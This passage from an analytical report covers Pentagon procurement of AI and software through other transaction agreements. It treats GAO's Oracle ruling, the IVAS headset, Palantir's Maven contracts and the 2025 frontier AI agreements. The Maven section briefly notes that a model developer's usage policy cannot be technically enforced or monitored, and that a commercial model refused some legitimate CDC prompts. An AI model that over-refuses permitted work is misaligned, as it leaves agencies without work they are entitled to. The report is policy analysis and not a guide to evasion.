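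Oracle protested on February 20. Nine days later, DoD leaders ordered the agreement's ceiling cut to $65 million and limited the work to Transportation Command. But both parties to the agreement had to sign any such change, and they had not done so. GAO noted that the ceiling therefore remained at $950 million, and that the Army had changed only the amount it intended to use.

### Why GAO heard the case

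Oracle argued that the Army had no authority to make this award, which is the only kind of OT protest that GAO reviews.

The Army replied that Oracle had no standing because it had never entered the competition. GAO disagreed because the call had described something different from what the command wanted. The call asked for geospatial services and data analytics, which the command did not need, and allowed for a government cloud or one on DoD premises, when the command would accept only a commercial one. The call also did not mention a production award. The Army pointed to a general announcement from 2016 that listed "possible follow-on production" among the benefits of working with the unit, but GAO found this "too vague and attenuated". Oracle could plausibly say that it would have competed if it had known what the command wanted and that a production award might follow.

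Inadequate notice thus got Oracle through the door. GAO's reasons for ruling against the Army were related but narrower.

### The two grounds, and one argument that failed

The first ground was that the prototype OT did not provide for a follow-on award. The Army admitted this but argued that the 2016 announcement had the same effect. GAO answered that the statute requires the provision to be in a "transaction", meaning the signed agreement, not in an announcement. An Army witness explained that officials did not plan for production when they awarded the prototype because "it's too early in the process."

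The second ground was the unfinished enclave work. The Army argued that REAN had completed the parts of the prototype going into production, and that this was enough. GAO read "the prototype project" to mean the whole project, including anything added by modification. The Army could not treat the modification as a valid addition to the prototype and then leave it out when deciding whether the prototype was complete.

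GAO also rejected Oracle's argument that moving software to a commercial cloud was an ordinary commercial service and so could not be a prototype, a decision that matters for commercial AI. It applied the definition of a prototype in DoD's guide, which included pilots and new military uses of commercial technology, and found that the original project qualified. Neither side could name a DoD office that had already managed a similar automated migration. Congress has since put a similar definition into the statute.

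GAO recommended that the Army terminate the production OT and pay Oracle's costs, but left two other complaints undecided. The first was that the Army had not obtained senior approval or notified Congress. The Army believed those duties applied only to prototypes. GAO disagreed, and the statute now has a separate approval threshold for production. The second was that the $950 million production OT lacked a clause giving GAO access to records, the only audit clause that section 4022 prescribes. This omission became an issue only because a competitor challenged the award. The agreements officer called it an "oversight", and the Army later argued that a clause letting its own officials inspect REAN's records served the same purpose.

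### How Congress relaxed the notice rule

In February 2022, DoD changed the DFARS so that a follow-on standard contract could skip competition only if both the solicitation for the prototype and the prototype OT had provided for it. Section 842 of the defense act for fiscal year 2023 removed the solicitation requirement, so DoD can now award the contract without competition even if the solicitation did not mention production.

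The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023), a final rule issued that May, updated the DFARS to match the statute. It also stated that the prototype OT must still provide for follow-on production. Before awarding a standard contract for that production, the contracting officer needs documents from the agreements officer showing that the OT had such a provision and that the other conditions are met. The DFARS does not govern production OTs, but they depend on the same subsection of the statute.

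The REAN award would therefore probably fail today on both of GAO's grounds. Section 842 has a larger effect on the companies that might compete. A large firm may reasonably ignore a call for a $2 million trial, and DoD no longer has to warn it that the trial could be the only competition for a production award hundreds of times larger. Oracle would also have a weaker argument for standing, although the call's misleading description of the work might still have been enough to establish it.

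### What rivals can protest today

At GAO, a rival can still make only the kind of argument Oracle made. It cannot ask GAO to decide that the agency picked the wrong company or should have used a standard contract. It generally must protest within 10 days of when it knew, or should have known, the basis for its protest. If the production award is a standard contract, the ordinary protest rules apply.

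The Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, has become more open to these cases. In February 2025 it released a ruling on Raytheon's challenge to a Missile Defense Agency award for interceptor development. Blank Rome's *Claims Court Breathes Life into Another Path to Protest OTAs* puts the award at $648.5 million and notes that losing companies had struggled to find a tribunal with jurisdiction. Bloomberg Government's *Raytheon Can Challenge Northrop's 'Other Transaction' Selection* (2025) reports that the government argued the court could not hear the case because an OT is not a procurement.

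Judge Armando Bonilla rejected that argument. Under the test, as the law firm Pillsbury describes it, the court can hear a protest when DoD uses an OT to acquire products or services for the government's direct benefit. The judge also called the court "the de facto forum" for OT protests, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *CFC Rejects Government’s “Narrow and Oversimplistic View” of Tucker Act Jurisdiction* (2025). The ruling let Raytheon's case proceed but did not decide whether the award was lawful.

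Production OTs fit this test well. *Measuring The Scope Of COFC's Telesto Bid Protest Ruling* (Clark, 2025), a Law360 article, describes an earlier case about a follow-on award for forklifts, in which the court took jurisdiction because the Army meant to use them in operations and not just for research or as prototypes. By the same reasoning, a model that thousands of service members use every day would seem to qualify. But the boundaries are unsettled. *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement* (McCarty, 2026) still described a gray zone divided among the claims court, GAO and the federal district courts.

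Protests are meant to protect competitors, so they provide safety oversight only by accident, if at all. A rival that wants the work can force DoD to defend its claim that a prototype was complete, but if no rival has the money or motive to sue, officials may never have to defend that claim outside the department.

### A headset with a $21.9 billion ceiling

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a much larger case, and it did not arise from a competitor's protest. The Army wanted goggles that would overlay maps, targets and other information on a soldier's view and help the soldier see in the dark. Microsoft adapted its commercial HoloLens headset, and prototyping began in 2018. The Army approved a move to rapid fielding in 2020 and awarded Microsoft the production agreement in March 2021, according to MeriTalk. The agreement was a 10-year OT with a ceiling of $21.88 billion.

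The headset was not ready when an under secretary of defense approved the fielding effort in 2021. The approval was conditional on the program correcting known technical deficiencies, and the program had to revise its plan the same year.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) then examined whether the Army had any way of knowing that soldiers would use the headset. Auditors interviewed program and testing officials and analyzed 56 survey questions from the latest major trial, held in April 2021, a month after the production award. The public version withholds the scores and describes them only as both positive and negative.

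The Army had surveyed soldiers repeatedly and used their answers to change the design, but it had never set a minimum score or other threshold below which officials would conclude that soldiers had rejected the headset. Army policy did not require one. Program officials told the auditors that soldiers who didn't love the headset would not use it. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

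The auditors made three recommendations: write an Army-wide policy on acceptance measures, set measures for this headset before its next trial, and check that it met them before production. The Army's acquisition chief rejected the first. He argued that soldiers' opinions depend on fatigue, weather and familiarity with older equipment, and that troops had at first been unenthusiastic about night vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. He also called the $21.88 billion figure misleading because it was a 10-year ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign militaries.

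Later spending showed that he was right about the ceiling. His argument about soldiers' opinions is weaker, because the auditors had asked each program to choose its own threshold, not for one fixed score for all Army equipment. The Army accepted the third recommendation, but without a threshold there was nothing definite to check. All three recommendations were unresolved when the audit came out.

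### What happened to the headsets

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* of June 2023 described faults in the headset's hardware and software. The Army had planned to field the first version in September 2021 and now expected to finish in 2024. In a demonstration in May and June 2022, the Pentagon's independent testing office found problems with reliability, the display in low light, comfort and soldiers' acceptance. Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* reported that in the office's 2022 trials, soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with the first version than with their existing equipment. Some had headaches, eye strain or motion sickness.

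By then the Army had received about 5,000 version 1.0 headsets and had about 5,000 of version 1.1 under contract. Version 1.1 had a better low-light sensor and more reliable software. Version 1.2 was a redesign that soldiers could mount on their helmets. The program had no current independent cost estimate.

The Army later reduced the program's scale and the value of the award. By April 2025, it had obligated about $1.4 billion, roughly 6 percent of the original ceiling. It had already started looking for a successor with an industry day in December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

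In June 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reported that nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions would go into storage, though some might be used for testing. After three acquisition efforts over eight years, the program had not delivered an operational capability. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that the more than 400 prototypes of version 1.2 performed better but cost too much to produce at scale. The Army also acknowledged that it had bought the earlier headsets before deciding not to field them. Task & Purpose put total spending at about $1.8 billion. The following month, Army Times (2026) reported that GAO's annual weapons assessment listed all three versions as not ready for fielding.

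The Army is using prototype OTs again for the successor to IVAS, this time with two companies (Schere, 2025, *Army awards contracts to Anduril, Rivet for next iteration of IVAS*). Anduril's agreement is worth $159 million and Rivet's $195 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). With two prototypes, the Army can reject one without starting over. An Anduril official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the Army could choose between them and make a production award in fiscal year 2028.

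The OT does not explain all of these problems. The lack of a minimum acceptance score came from a gap in the Army's testing policy, and a standard contract could have omitted one just as easily. An assistant inspector general told a House hearing in June 2026 that fast-moving requirements had pushed the program toward immature technologies, which could happen under any type of agreement. DoD officials similarly told GAO that a well-written OT cannot make up for a poorly planned acquisition.

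The production OT limited the loss because its ceiling did not commit the Army to spend the money. But the strongest checks came from outside the agreement. Congress withheld $350 million in procurement funds for fiscal year 2022 until the headset went through operational testing and the Army briefed the appropriations committees. Congress also restricted funds until the Army reported on whether the headset was reliable enough for certain operational needs.

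### Why the prototype's success criteria matter more for software

The headset program gave the Army several natural stopping points, because Microsoft had to manufacture each batch and testers could try one version before the Army ordered many of the next. Software offers fewer such points. Once a model runs on a military network, expanding from 200 users to 200,000 may take only more licenses and computing capacity.

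DoD can still write tests into the production agreement, and an office can demand them before it places an order. Section 4022 requires neither, and its only performance condition is that the prototype be completed. The success criteria in the prototype OT may therefore be the last point at which a failed test can legally hold up the purchase. If the criteria require only six months of access and a final report, a model that gives poor answers can still complete its prototype project. The wording of these criteria matters in any prototype OT for AI, including the four frontier AI agreements of 2025.

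A missed goal may count for little when DoD decides whether to award a production OT. In 2018, DoD awarded a prototype OT for the National Background Investigation Services, a large software system to support background checks for most federal agencies. The responsible agency had planned to deploy it fully in 2019 but ran into several delays. It still awarded a production OT in 2021 and had obligated $324 million by April 2025. GAO had found that the program lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate.

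Strict criteria can also cause problems, because officials who set them on the first day, before the prototype has shown what the technology can do, may choose the wrong ones. The headset's managers had a reasonable case for letting soldiers' comments shape the design as it developed. That case supports revising a threshold openly during the project, but it doesn't justify having no threshold when the production award is ready for signature.

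### When a changing model counts as complete

REAN's first job had a clear end because someone could count the six applications, but work on a language model has no comparable end point, since the developer may keep changing the model during and after the prototype.

Suppose an Army office tests a model that drafts maintenance reports, and the prototype OT defines success as no more than two serious errors in 100 reports. In June the model makes one, and the office declares the project complete. The developer replaces the model with a new version in September, and the Army signs a production award in October. That winter, soldiers use the new version, which the office did not test during the prototype project.

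The Army could argue that it met the statute's condition because the company finished the project described in the agreement. A rival could reply that follow-on production means producing or sustaining what the prototype demonstrated, and that nobody has demonstrated anything about the new version. GAO's Oracle decision doesn't settle the point because the enclave work in that case was plainly unfinished, whereas here the company finished the work but delivered a different product.

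The decision creates a second difficulty, because work added by modification becomes part of the prototype project and the company has to finish it. If the office keeps adding new versions or tasks as they become available, the project may never be complete. "Agile development", which the statute lists as a prototype activity, makes this more likely because teams release software in increments, with no obvious last one. Officials who want to reach production then have a reason to keep the prototype's scope narrow or to define completion by a date. Either choice makes the legal condition easier to satisfy and the test less informative.

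An agreements officer can avoid some of this by naming a specific version of the model in the success criteria, along with the tests it must pass. Separate prototype projects for separate tasks would also help, since a late addition to one would not delay the others. Neither step covers versions released after the production award, so the production agreement needs a clause that requires the developer to repeat the tests after each significant update. The clause should also let the government keep the old version, or stop paying, if the new one fails. A developer may well resist this, because keeping old versions running for one customer is expensive. The government will have more leverage to get the clause while rival prototypes are still competing than after it has chosen a single supplier.

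## Palantir's Maven contract: raising a ceiling and passing on a model's terms

The Maven Smart System also went from prototype to production without a second competition, but DoD used a standard contract instead of an OT for the production award. Maven is software that collects military data on a single map and helps officers find and strike targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests. Palantir, a data analytics company, then became the main industry partner.

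In a typical use, computer-vision models search satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user picks a target, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to CSIS.

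### The 2024 award and the 2025 increase

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir an IDIQ contract for Maven on behalf of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which funds it. The contract is fixed-price, with a ceiling of $480 million and an end date of May 28, 2029, according to DoD's announcement, which HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012* reprints with a copy of the federal award record. Palantir said the first order was worth $153 million. The CDAO separately awarded Palantir a $33 million prototype OT.

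The announcement describes the purchase as a "prototype", but the award record calls it a production follow-on to a successful prototype OT. The record lists Palantir as the only contract holder and the follow-on rule as the reason for not competing the award. GAO found that DoD could not reliably count awards of this kind. The contract is exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, so choosing the FAR did not bring the accounting burden that OT supporters warn about.

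A year later, on May 20, 2025, the Army added $795 million through modification P00005, according to the DoD announcement reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. This raised the ceiling to $1.275 billion and left the end date unchanged. An Army official said in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) that the Army wanted the contract ready for future demand and that "no acquisition decisions have been made." Maven had more than 20,000 active users at the time, more than double the number in January.

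The Army did not need the extra room right away. The award record, last modified in September 2025, lists obligations of $292.7 million, well below even the original ceiling. (HigherGov's summary also gives $328.9 million as the amount obligated, but its own breakdown shows that this figure includes $36.2 million not yet obligated.)

### What a higher ceiling does not reopen

An agency raises a ceiling by modifying an existing contract, so no other company can bid for the added amount. GAO notes that the FAR establishes a preference for IDIQ contracts with two or more holders, who can then compete for orders, but agencies apply that preference when they first award the contract. Palantir is the only holder of the Maven contract, so it does not compete with other companies for orders, whether the ceiling is $480 million or $1.275 billion.

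The main legal limit is the scope test. GAO and the courts ask whether the modified contract is materially different from the original. They consider the type of work, the contract's length and cost, and whether companies could have expected such a change from the original solicitation. If it is materially different, the agency must compete the new work or justify not doing so.

Modification P00005 would probably pass the test. The Army was still buying Maven licenses, and the end date was the same. Only the ceiling had changed, though it rose by a factor of 2.7. The test also fits this contract poorly because the Army awarded the contract without competition. A rival could hardly argue that the original $480 million ceiling had misled it about the contract's value, since it had no chance to bid at that value either.

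The software included in Maven licenses had also changed. In November 2024, six months after the Maven award, Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic to offer its model Claude on classified networks. According to CSIS, Claude then powered Maven's language features, which let users question documents and build assistants. Adding a feature to licensed software is unlikely to fail the scope test, even when the feature is a general-purpose model that the product lacked at the time of the award.

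A higher ceiling also affects which protests a rival can bring. Federal law bars most protests against individual orders, except those claiming that an order exceeds the contract's scope, period or maximum value. It also allows protests over orders above a threshold in the tens of millions of dollars, but this mainly helps other contract holders that lost the order, and the Maven contract has no other holders.

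If the CDAO had kept ordering past the $480 million ceiling, a rival could have protested the order that exceeded it. Once modification P00005 raised the ceiling, the same order was within it, and the rival would have had to challenge the modification itself. GAO treats most modifications as contract administration, which it does not review, though it will hear a claim that a modification goes beyond the contract's scope. The rival would also have had to meet GAO's 10-day deadline, and DoD's public notice was a single paragraph.

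Whether the increase needed high-level approval depends on how the Army classified it. A change within scope may require only the contracting officer's signature and the Army's internal reviews. If the Army treated the $795 million as new work, it needed a legal basis for giving that work to Palantir without competition, and the senior procurement executive must approve the written justification when the sum is this large. Section 4022's approval rules set no separate requirement for a later increase. The announcement of P00005 does not state a legal basis.

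None of these rules requires an agency to reconsider safety terms. The Army could more than double the ceiling without checking whether the original testing requirements, if there were any, still suited a product that now included a language model.

### One agreement in place of 75

Ten weeks after raising the Maven ceiling, the Army signed a much larger contract with Palantir. The Department of War's *Contracts For Aug. 1, 2025* (2025) lists an enterprise agreement with a ceiling of $10 billion, awarded on July 31, 2025 and running to July 31, 2035. The U.S. Army (2025) said the agreement replaced 75 contracts, 15 of them prime contracts and 60 related ones. Dastin reported for Reuters that the agreement gives the Army volume discounts and does not commit it to any new purchase.

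The award record, copied in HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039*, lists the agreement as not competed, although the official notice states that the Army solicited bids over the internet and received one. The record's stated reason is that only one company could provide the product, which is close to true by definition when the product is Palantir's own software. A competition would have had to come earlier, when officials decided that they needed Palantir's software and not just software that did the same job.

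Other agencies can use the agreement, and a single order can be as large as $1 billion, more than twice the original Maven ceiling. NASA has used it to combine safety data for its Moon and Mars missions, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-80MSFC26F0010*. The Defense Information Systems Agency ordered trial licenses for its financial staff, and HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W9128Z25FA010* states that all terms of the Army's agreement apply. The terms the Army negotiated in July 2025 therefore govern purchases by offices that may have had no part in the negotiation.

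The Army has begun to buy Maven under this enterprise agreement. In January 2026 Army Sustainment Command placed a one-year order worth up to $3.2 million, recorded in HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC26F0043*. The order is small, but it falls under different rules from the 2024 contract, which did not use commercial procedures. Under the enterprise agreement, the Army buys as a commercial customer, with fewer prescribed clauses. The standard commercial clause also requires both sides to agree in writing to any change in terms, so an officer who wants to add a testing duty midway needs Palantir's consent.

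### Maven's status in 2026

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own place in the budget. He also ordered the Pentagon to move all oversight of Maven within 30 days to the CDAO, which had previously shared it with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. CSIS estimates that Maven had about 80,000 users by then, but extrapolated this from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

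DoD's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026). That one-year request exceeds the 2024 contract's ceiling for all five years. If Congress provides the money and DoD spends it on Palantir licenses, officials will have to raise the ceiling again, sign a new contract, or place the orders under the Army's enterprise agreement, which would require no new contract or modification.

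A second Feinberg memo, dated August 4, 2026 and titled "Funding Palantir", shows why that option matters. It directed officials to fund up to $243.9 million in Palantir services through March 2027 and to look for more money through 2028. It credited the company with helping DoD understand delays in producing and maintaining munitions, but did not name the products to buy. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, noted that the memo did not mention the justifications required for sole-source work. A department official called the memo "standard practice" and told DefenseScoop that similar memos covered other companies.

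The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* (2026) argued that a contracting officer would have to sign a written justification before DoD could spend the money. A new contract awarded without competition would require one, but an order under the enterprise agreement might not. The Army had to justify skipping competition when it signed that agreement, and an order can rely on the same justification if it covers the work. In that case, DoD could lawfully spend the whole $243.9 million without justifying its choice of Palantir again.

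### Where DoD could have added testing duties

Officials had several opportunities to require testing or reporting. They could have written the duties into the 2024 contract or its first $153 million order. They could also have added them in P00005, when both sides were already amending the contract and Palantir presumably wanted the higher ceiling. Duties in the enterprise agreement would have applied most widely because its terms cover so many buyers. Now that Maven is a program of record, the CDAO has a reason to set requirements for the whole system, but it would still have to write any duty on Palantir into a contract or an order.

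DoD has more leverage when placing a nine-figure order than when raising the ceiling, because Palantir gains little from a higher ceiling until an order arrives. That leverage increases if the office can delay the order until Palantir agrees to the tests.

The public records don't show whether officials used any of these chances. DoD's announcements and the award database list amounts, dates, contract types and reasons for skipping competition, but they don't reproduce clauses. They describe P00005 only as a purchase of "software licenses". The public entry would look the same whether DoD attached detailed testing duties to the licenses, tested Maven through its own programs without adding testing terms to the contract, or did neither.

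### How a model's terms pass through Palantir

Maven uses language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, software that connects a model to data and tools. Palantir gets the models from their developers, so a soldier's use of a model falls under two separate agreements: the developer's license to Palantir and Palantir's contract with the government.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this arrangement in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and DoD. From March 2025, DoD used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, "through Anthropic partner platforms". Those partners agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one, but it still prohibited the two uses later at issue in the lawsuit. The court found that the policy was purely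 contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how DoD used the model.

Suppose an Army unit uses Claude inside Maven for something the policy forbids. Anthropic would probably not find out. If it did, its claim under the license would be against Palantir, which accepted the policy, not against the unit. Anthropic could demand that Palantir stop the use, or it could end the license. If Palantir's contract with the government included the same restriction, Palantir could enforce it. Otherwise, Palantir might have to choose between breaking its license and withholding a service it had promised the Army. Anthropic signed its own agreement with the CDAO in July 2025, but that did not make it a party to the Maven contract.

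The government also holds its rights through Palantir. The CDAO can require Palantir to report errors in Maven, keep logs or test the whole system. But Palantir can't hand over Anthropic's internal evaluations or promise notice before the model changes unless its license gives it those rights. Officials who want such terms need Palantir to negotiate them with Anthropic as well. The new limits on passing clauses down to commercial subcontractors make that negotiation more important.

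Some useful information may already exist on the government's side. Claude Gov has a limited monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt. The tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A contract could require someone at the CDAO or Palantir to review the scores and report patterns of misuse, which would cost much less than building a new monitoring system.

The arrangement can work when all the parties want the same result. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome. A disagreement over what the military may do is harder to resolve this way, because the partner may have no power to settle it.

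DoD has tried to remove the usage limits at both levels. In fall 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors and subcontractors, which would have covered companies like Palantir. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every DoD contract "through which AI services are procured", which is broad enough to cover a platform contract. But Palantir cannot grant the government more rights to a model than it has. If it signs such a clause while the developer's policy still applies, the clause and the policy conflict, and Palantir carries the risk.

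A platform company can respond by switching models. Palantir says its software can work with many models, and its chief executive said in March 2026 that its products would probably add others besides Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, acknowledged that integrating a new model into classified systems takes a lot of work. Each switch brings a different usage policy and makes earlier test results less useful. But a switch may not require a contract modification if the license promises only access to Maven's features. A buyer that wants new tests when the model changes should require them in the contract in advance.

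### Efficient buying or fewer checks

The Army justifies large agreements mostly on cost and speed. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told reporters the Palantir deal would be "one of many" such agreements, according to Defense One's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025). In March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) announced a similar contract with the defense company Anduril to replace more than 120 separate procurement actions. Buying software directly also removes the fees that other contractors add when they resell it.

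Consolidation could also improve oversight. Negotiators with up to $10 billion to spend might get strong testing and reporting clauses for every buyer at once, while an officer making a $3 million purchase has little hope of changing Palantir's terms. Maven's design also leaves some room for competition. The CDAO has set up ways for other companies to bring their applications onto Maven's government-owned data environment, so they can compete to add tools to Maven, though not to replace Palantir's platform.

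Critics say the department is losing chances to reconsider whether to keep buying from the same company. About half of Palantir's $3.2 billion in federal contract obligations since 2024 came from noncompetitive awards, according to data cited by The Next Web. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) notes that the enterprise agreement also came four months after the Army canceled plans for a separate $10 billion software contract. When 75 contracts become one, fewer officers read the terms, and a clause left out of the agreement is missing for every office until one adds it to an order.

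The critics have a stronger case on competition than on safety. There is no public evidence that the 75 earlier contracts had better testing terms, and many small contracts can all omit the same terms. But the Army's savings don't resolve the concern about scrutiny either. If its negotiators did use their leverage to get strong testing and reporting clauses, the Army could show this most simply by publishing those clauses with prices and classified details removed.

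## The four $200 million frontier AI agreements of 2025

Maven's users reached Claude through Palantir, but in the summer of 2025 the CDAO also signed agreements directly with the companies that develop frontier models. OpenAI received the first on June 16. On July 14, the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) listed three more, with Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is almost certainly a legal entity of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because CDAO (2025) announced xAI as the remaining partner the same day.

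All four agreements are prototype OTs with the same basic terms. Each has a stated value of $200 million, an initial obligation of $1,999,998 and an estimated completion date of July 2026. The government pays a "fixed amount" under each, so the price does not depend on the company's costs and officials have little reason to examine them. The notices describe the work in one sentence, as prototypes of frontier AI for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means administration. The CDAO added that it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out the steps of a task instead of only answering questions.

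The four agreements are OTs, so the parties had to negotiate nearly every term on testing, audits and use. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* mistakenly called them IDIQ contracts, which would have come with FAR and DFARS clauses. The combined figure of $800 million assumes that the CDAO exercises every option on all four agreements, which "isn't guaranteed", according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

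### How the CDAO chose the companies

The federal award records list all four agreements as competed through a "program solicitation". HigherGov has copies of the records for OpenAI (*HQ08832590012*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*). None of the four copies links to a solicitation, and those for OpenAI and Anthropic list the number of bidders as "not applicable".

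The agreements most likely came through an open call that the CDAO ran on its Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a standing commercial solutions opening. CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area* invited companies to submit five-minute video pitches from May 1, 2025, and promised rolling awards starting that month. Companies already in the marketplace did not have to apply again. The CDAO might ask for a demonstration and might prefer companies whose products already ran on government networks.

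The agreements match the call in subject and timing, but less closely in amount. The CDAO expected to award about $50 million through the call in fiscal year 2025, spread over several contracts for platforms, applications, supporting tools and computing. The four ceilings total $800 million, 16 times that amount. The initial obligations total just under $8 million, though, so the agreements could have fit within the $50 million if the CDAO counted only the money it was committing.

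If the four companies were selected through this call, they may not have competed directly with one another. In a rolling call, officials can judge each pitch as it arrives and fund as many as they like. The process can also move quickly. The CDAO signed with OpenAI 46 days after the call opened.

The choice of xAI drew the most criticism. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether officials had discussed the agreement with Musk while he was working for the government. Her letter quoted a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI award "came out of nowhere" after DoD had considered other companies for months (summarized in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025). She also asked for xAI's scope of work, DoD's plans for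 xAI's chatbot Grok, and the name of the person who would be accountable for its failures.

One former official's account doesn't establish favoritism, and a late entrant isn't unusual in a call that accepts pitches at any time. But such a call also gives outsiders little to check, because there is no ranking of bidders and losing companies may never learn that they weren't chosen.

The award records list the agreements as "competed," so a few weeks of video pitches may be the only competition for a much larger follow-on production purchase.

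### One percent of the ceiling

DoD committed far less money to the OpenAI agreement than its $200 million ceiling allowed. It obligated $1,999,998 at signing. In the nine months to March 31, 2026, when officials last modified the award record, DoD extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised the obligated total by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

The new total was almost exactly 1 percent of the ceiling, which left $198,000,001 that DoD could spend but had not promised. The record includes no explanation for the extra dollar. It may have been a token sum to support the extension, since officials often attach a nominal amount to a change made for another purpose. No later obligation appears in the record, although public award data can lag.

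When DoD announced the OpenAI award, Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted it with other large technology contracts, which have huge advertised values but spread the money over years and guarantee only a small part. That contrast was reasonable in June 2025 because the award had a one-year schedule, but in the record from March 2026 the award looks much more like those other contracts.

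In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, signed a one-year, $3.5 million prototype OT with OpenAI and obligated the full amount at once, according to HigherGov. That was 75 percent more than DoD had obligated under its $200 million agreement with the company.

The award database makes the gap hard to see. It lists the "potential award" to OpenAI as $1,999,999, so a researcher who added up potential values would miss 99 percent of the ceiling. OTs also do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, as Poulson notes in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*. The government has begun to phase out anonymous access to the procurement database that did list them.

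DoD has some leverage because it has obligated little of the money and can refuse to fund the next piece of work until a company passes a test. But the companies do not depend on the money. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, so even the full $200 million would have been 2 percent of a year's revenue at that rate.

### Which figure gives GAO access to records

The $200 million ceiling is 40 times the $5 million threshold for GAO's access to records, while the obligated total is less than half the threshold.

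Section 4022 is not explicit about which figure counts for the audit provision. Its approval thresholds expressly include all options, so the $200 million figure determined who had to approve these agreements. The audit provision lacks that language. A company could argue that Congress left options out deliberately, and that an option provides for no payment until DoD exercises it.

The $5 million threshold is still better read as applying to an agreement's ceiling than to the money DoD has committed so far. The audit provision covers agreements that "provide for" payments, whether or not DoD has already committed the money, and each of these agreements sets terms for payments of up to $200 million. Counting only committed money would also be awkward in practice, because an agreement could start without the audit clause, and officials would have to add it by modification, with the company's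 consent, as soon as funding passed $5 million.

Even if the ceiling counts, some of the companies may have been exempt because they were new to government audits. Anthropic might have qualified, because DoD had been using Claude through partner companies that held the government contracts. OpenAI already had projects with the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the Treasury Department, so whether it qualified depends on the terms of those deals. Google's public-sector business sells to many agencies and probably would have found it harder to qualify. The award records don't show whether any of the four agreements contains the clause.

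### What the companies agreed to do

Most of what the public knows about the tasks comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that The Intercept, a news outlet, filed with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. By September 2026, The Intercept had obtained more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments, many heavily redacted, which it describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. DoD and OpenAI say that some of the OpenAI pages, which contain a disputed clause on how often models refuse requests, were drafts that DoD released by mistake.

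The central task is to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses range from combat and intelligence to logistics. All four agreements also call for repeated refinement of the models for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies therefore agreed to adapt their products to military work, not just supply access to them.

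The companies' products differed somewhat. Google offered its specialized AI chips through the cloud, along with software agents and data centers in the contiguous United States, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. Anthropic pointed to its Claude Gov models and an enterprise version of Claude. OpenAI emphasized administrative uses, such as improving health care for service members and their families, and "proactive cyber defense".

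Much of the remaining work is advisory. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or decision. The companies also give briefings on how their models perform, how other customers use them and where the technology is heading. Google agreed to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief DoD, in classified and unclassified settings, on how US adversaries use AI.

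In turn, DoD may give the companies test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its own plans for adopting AI. The companies then comment on those plans.

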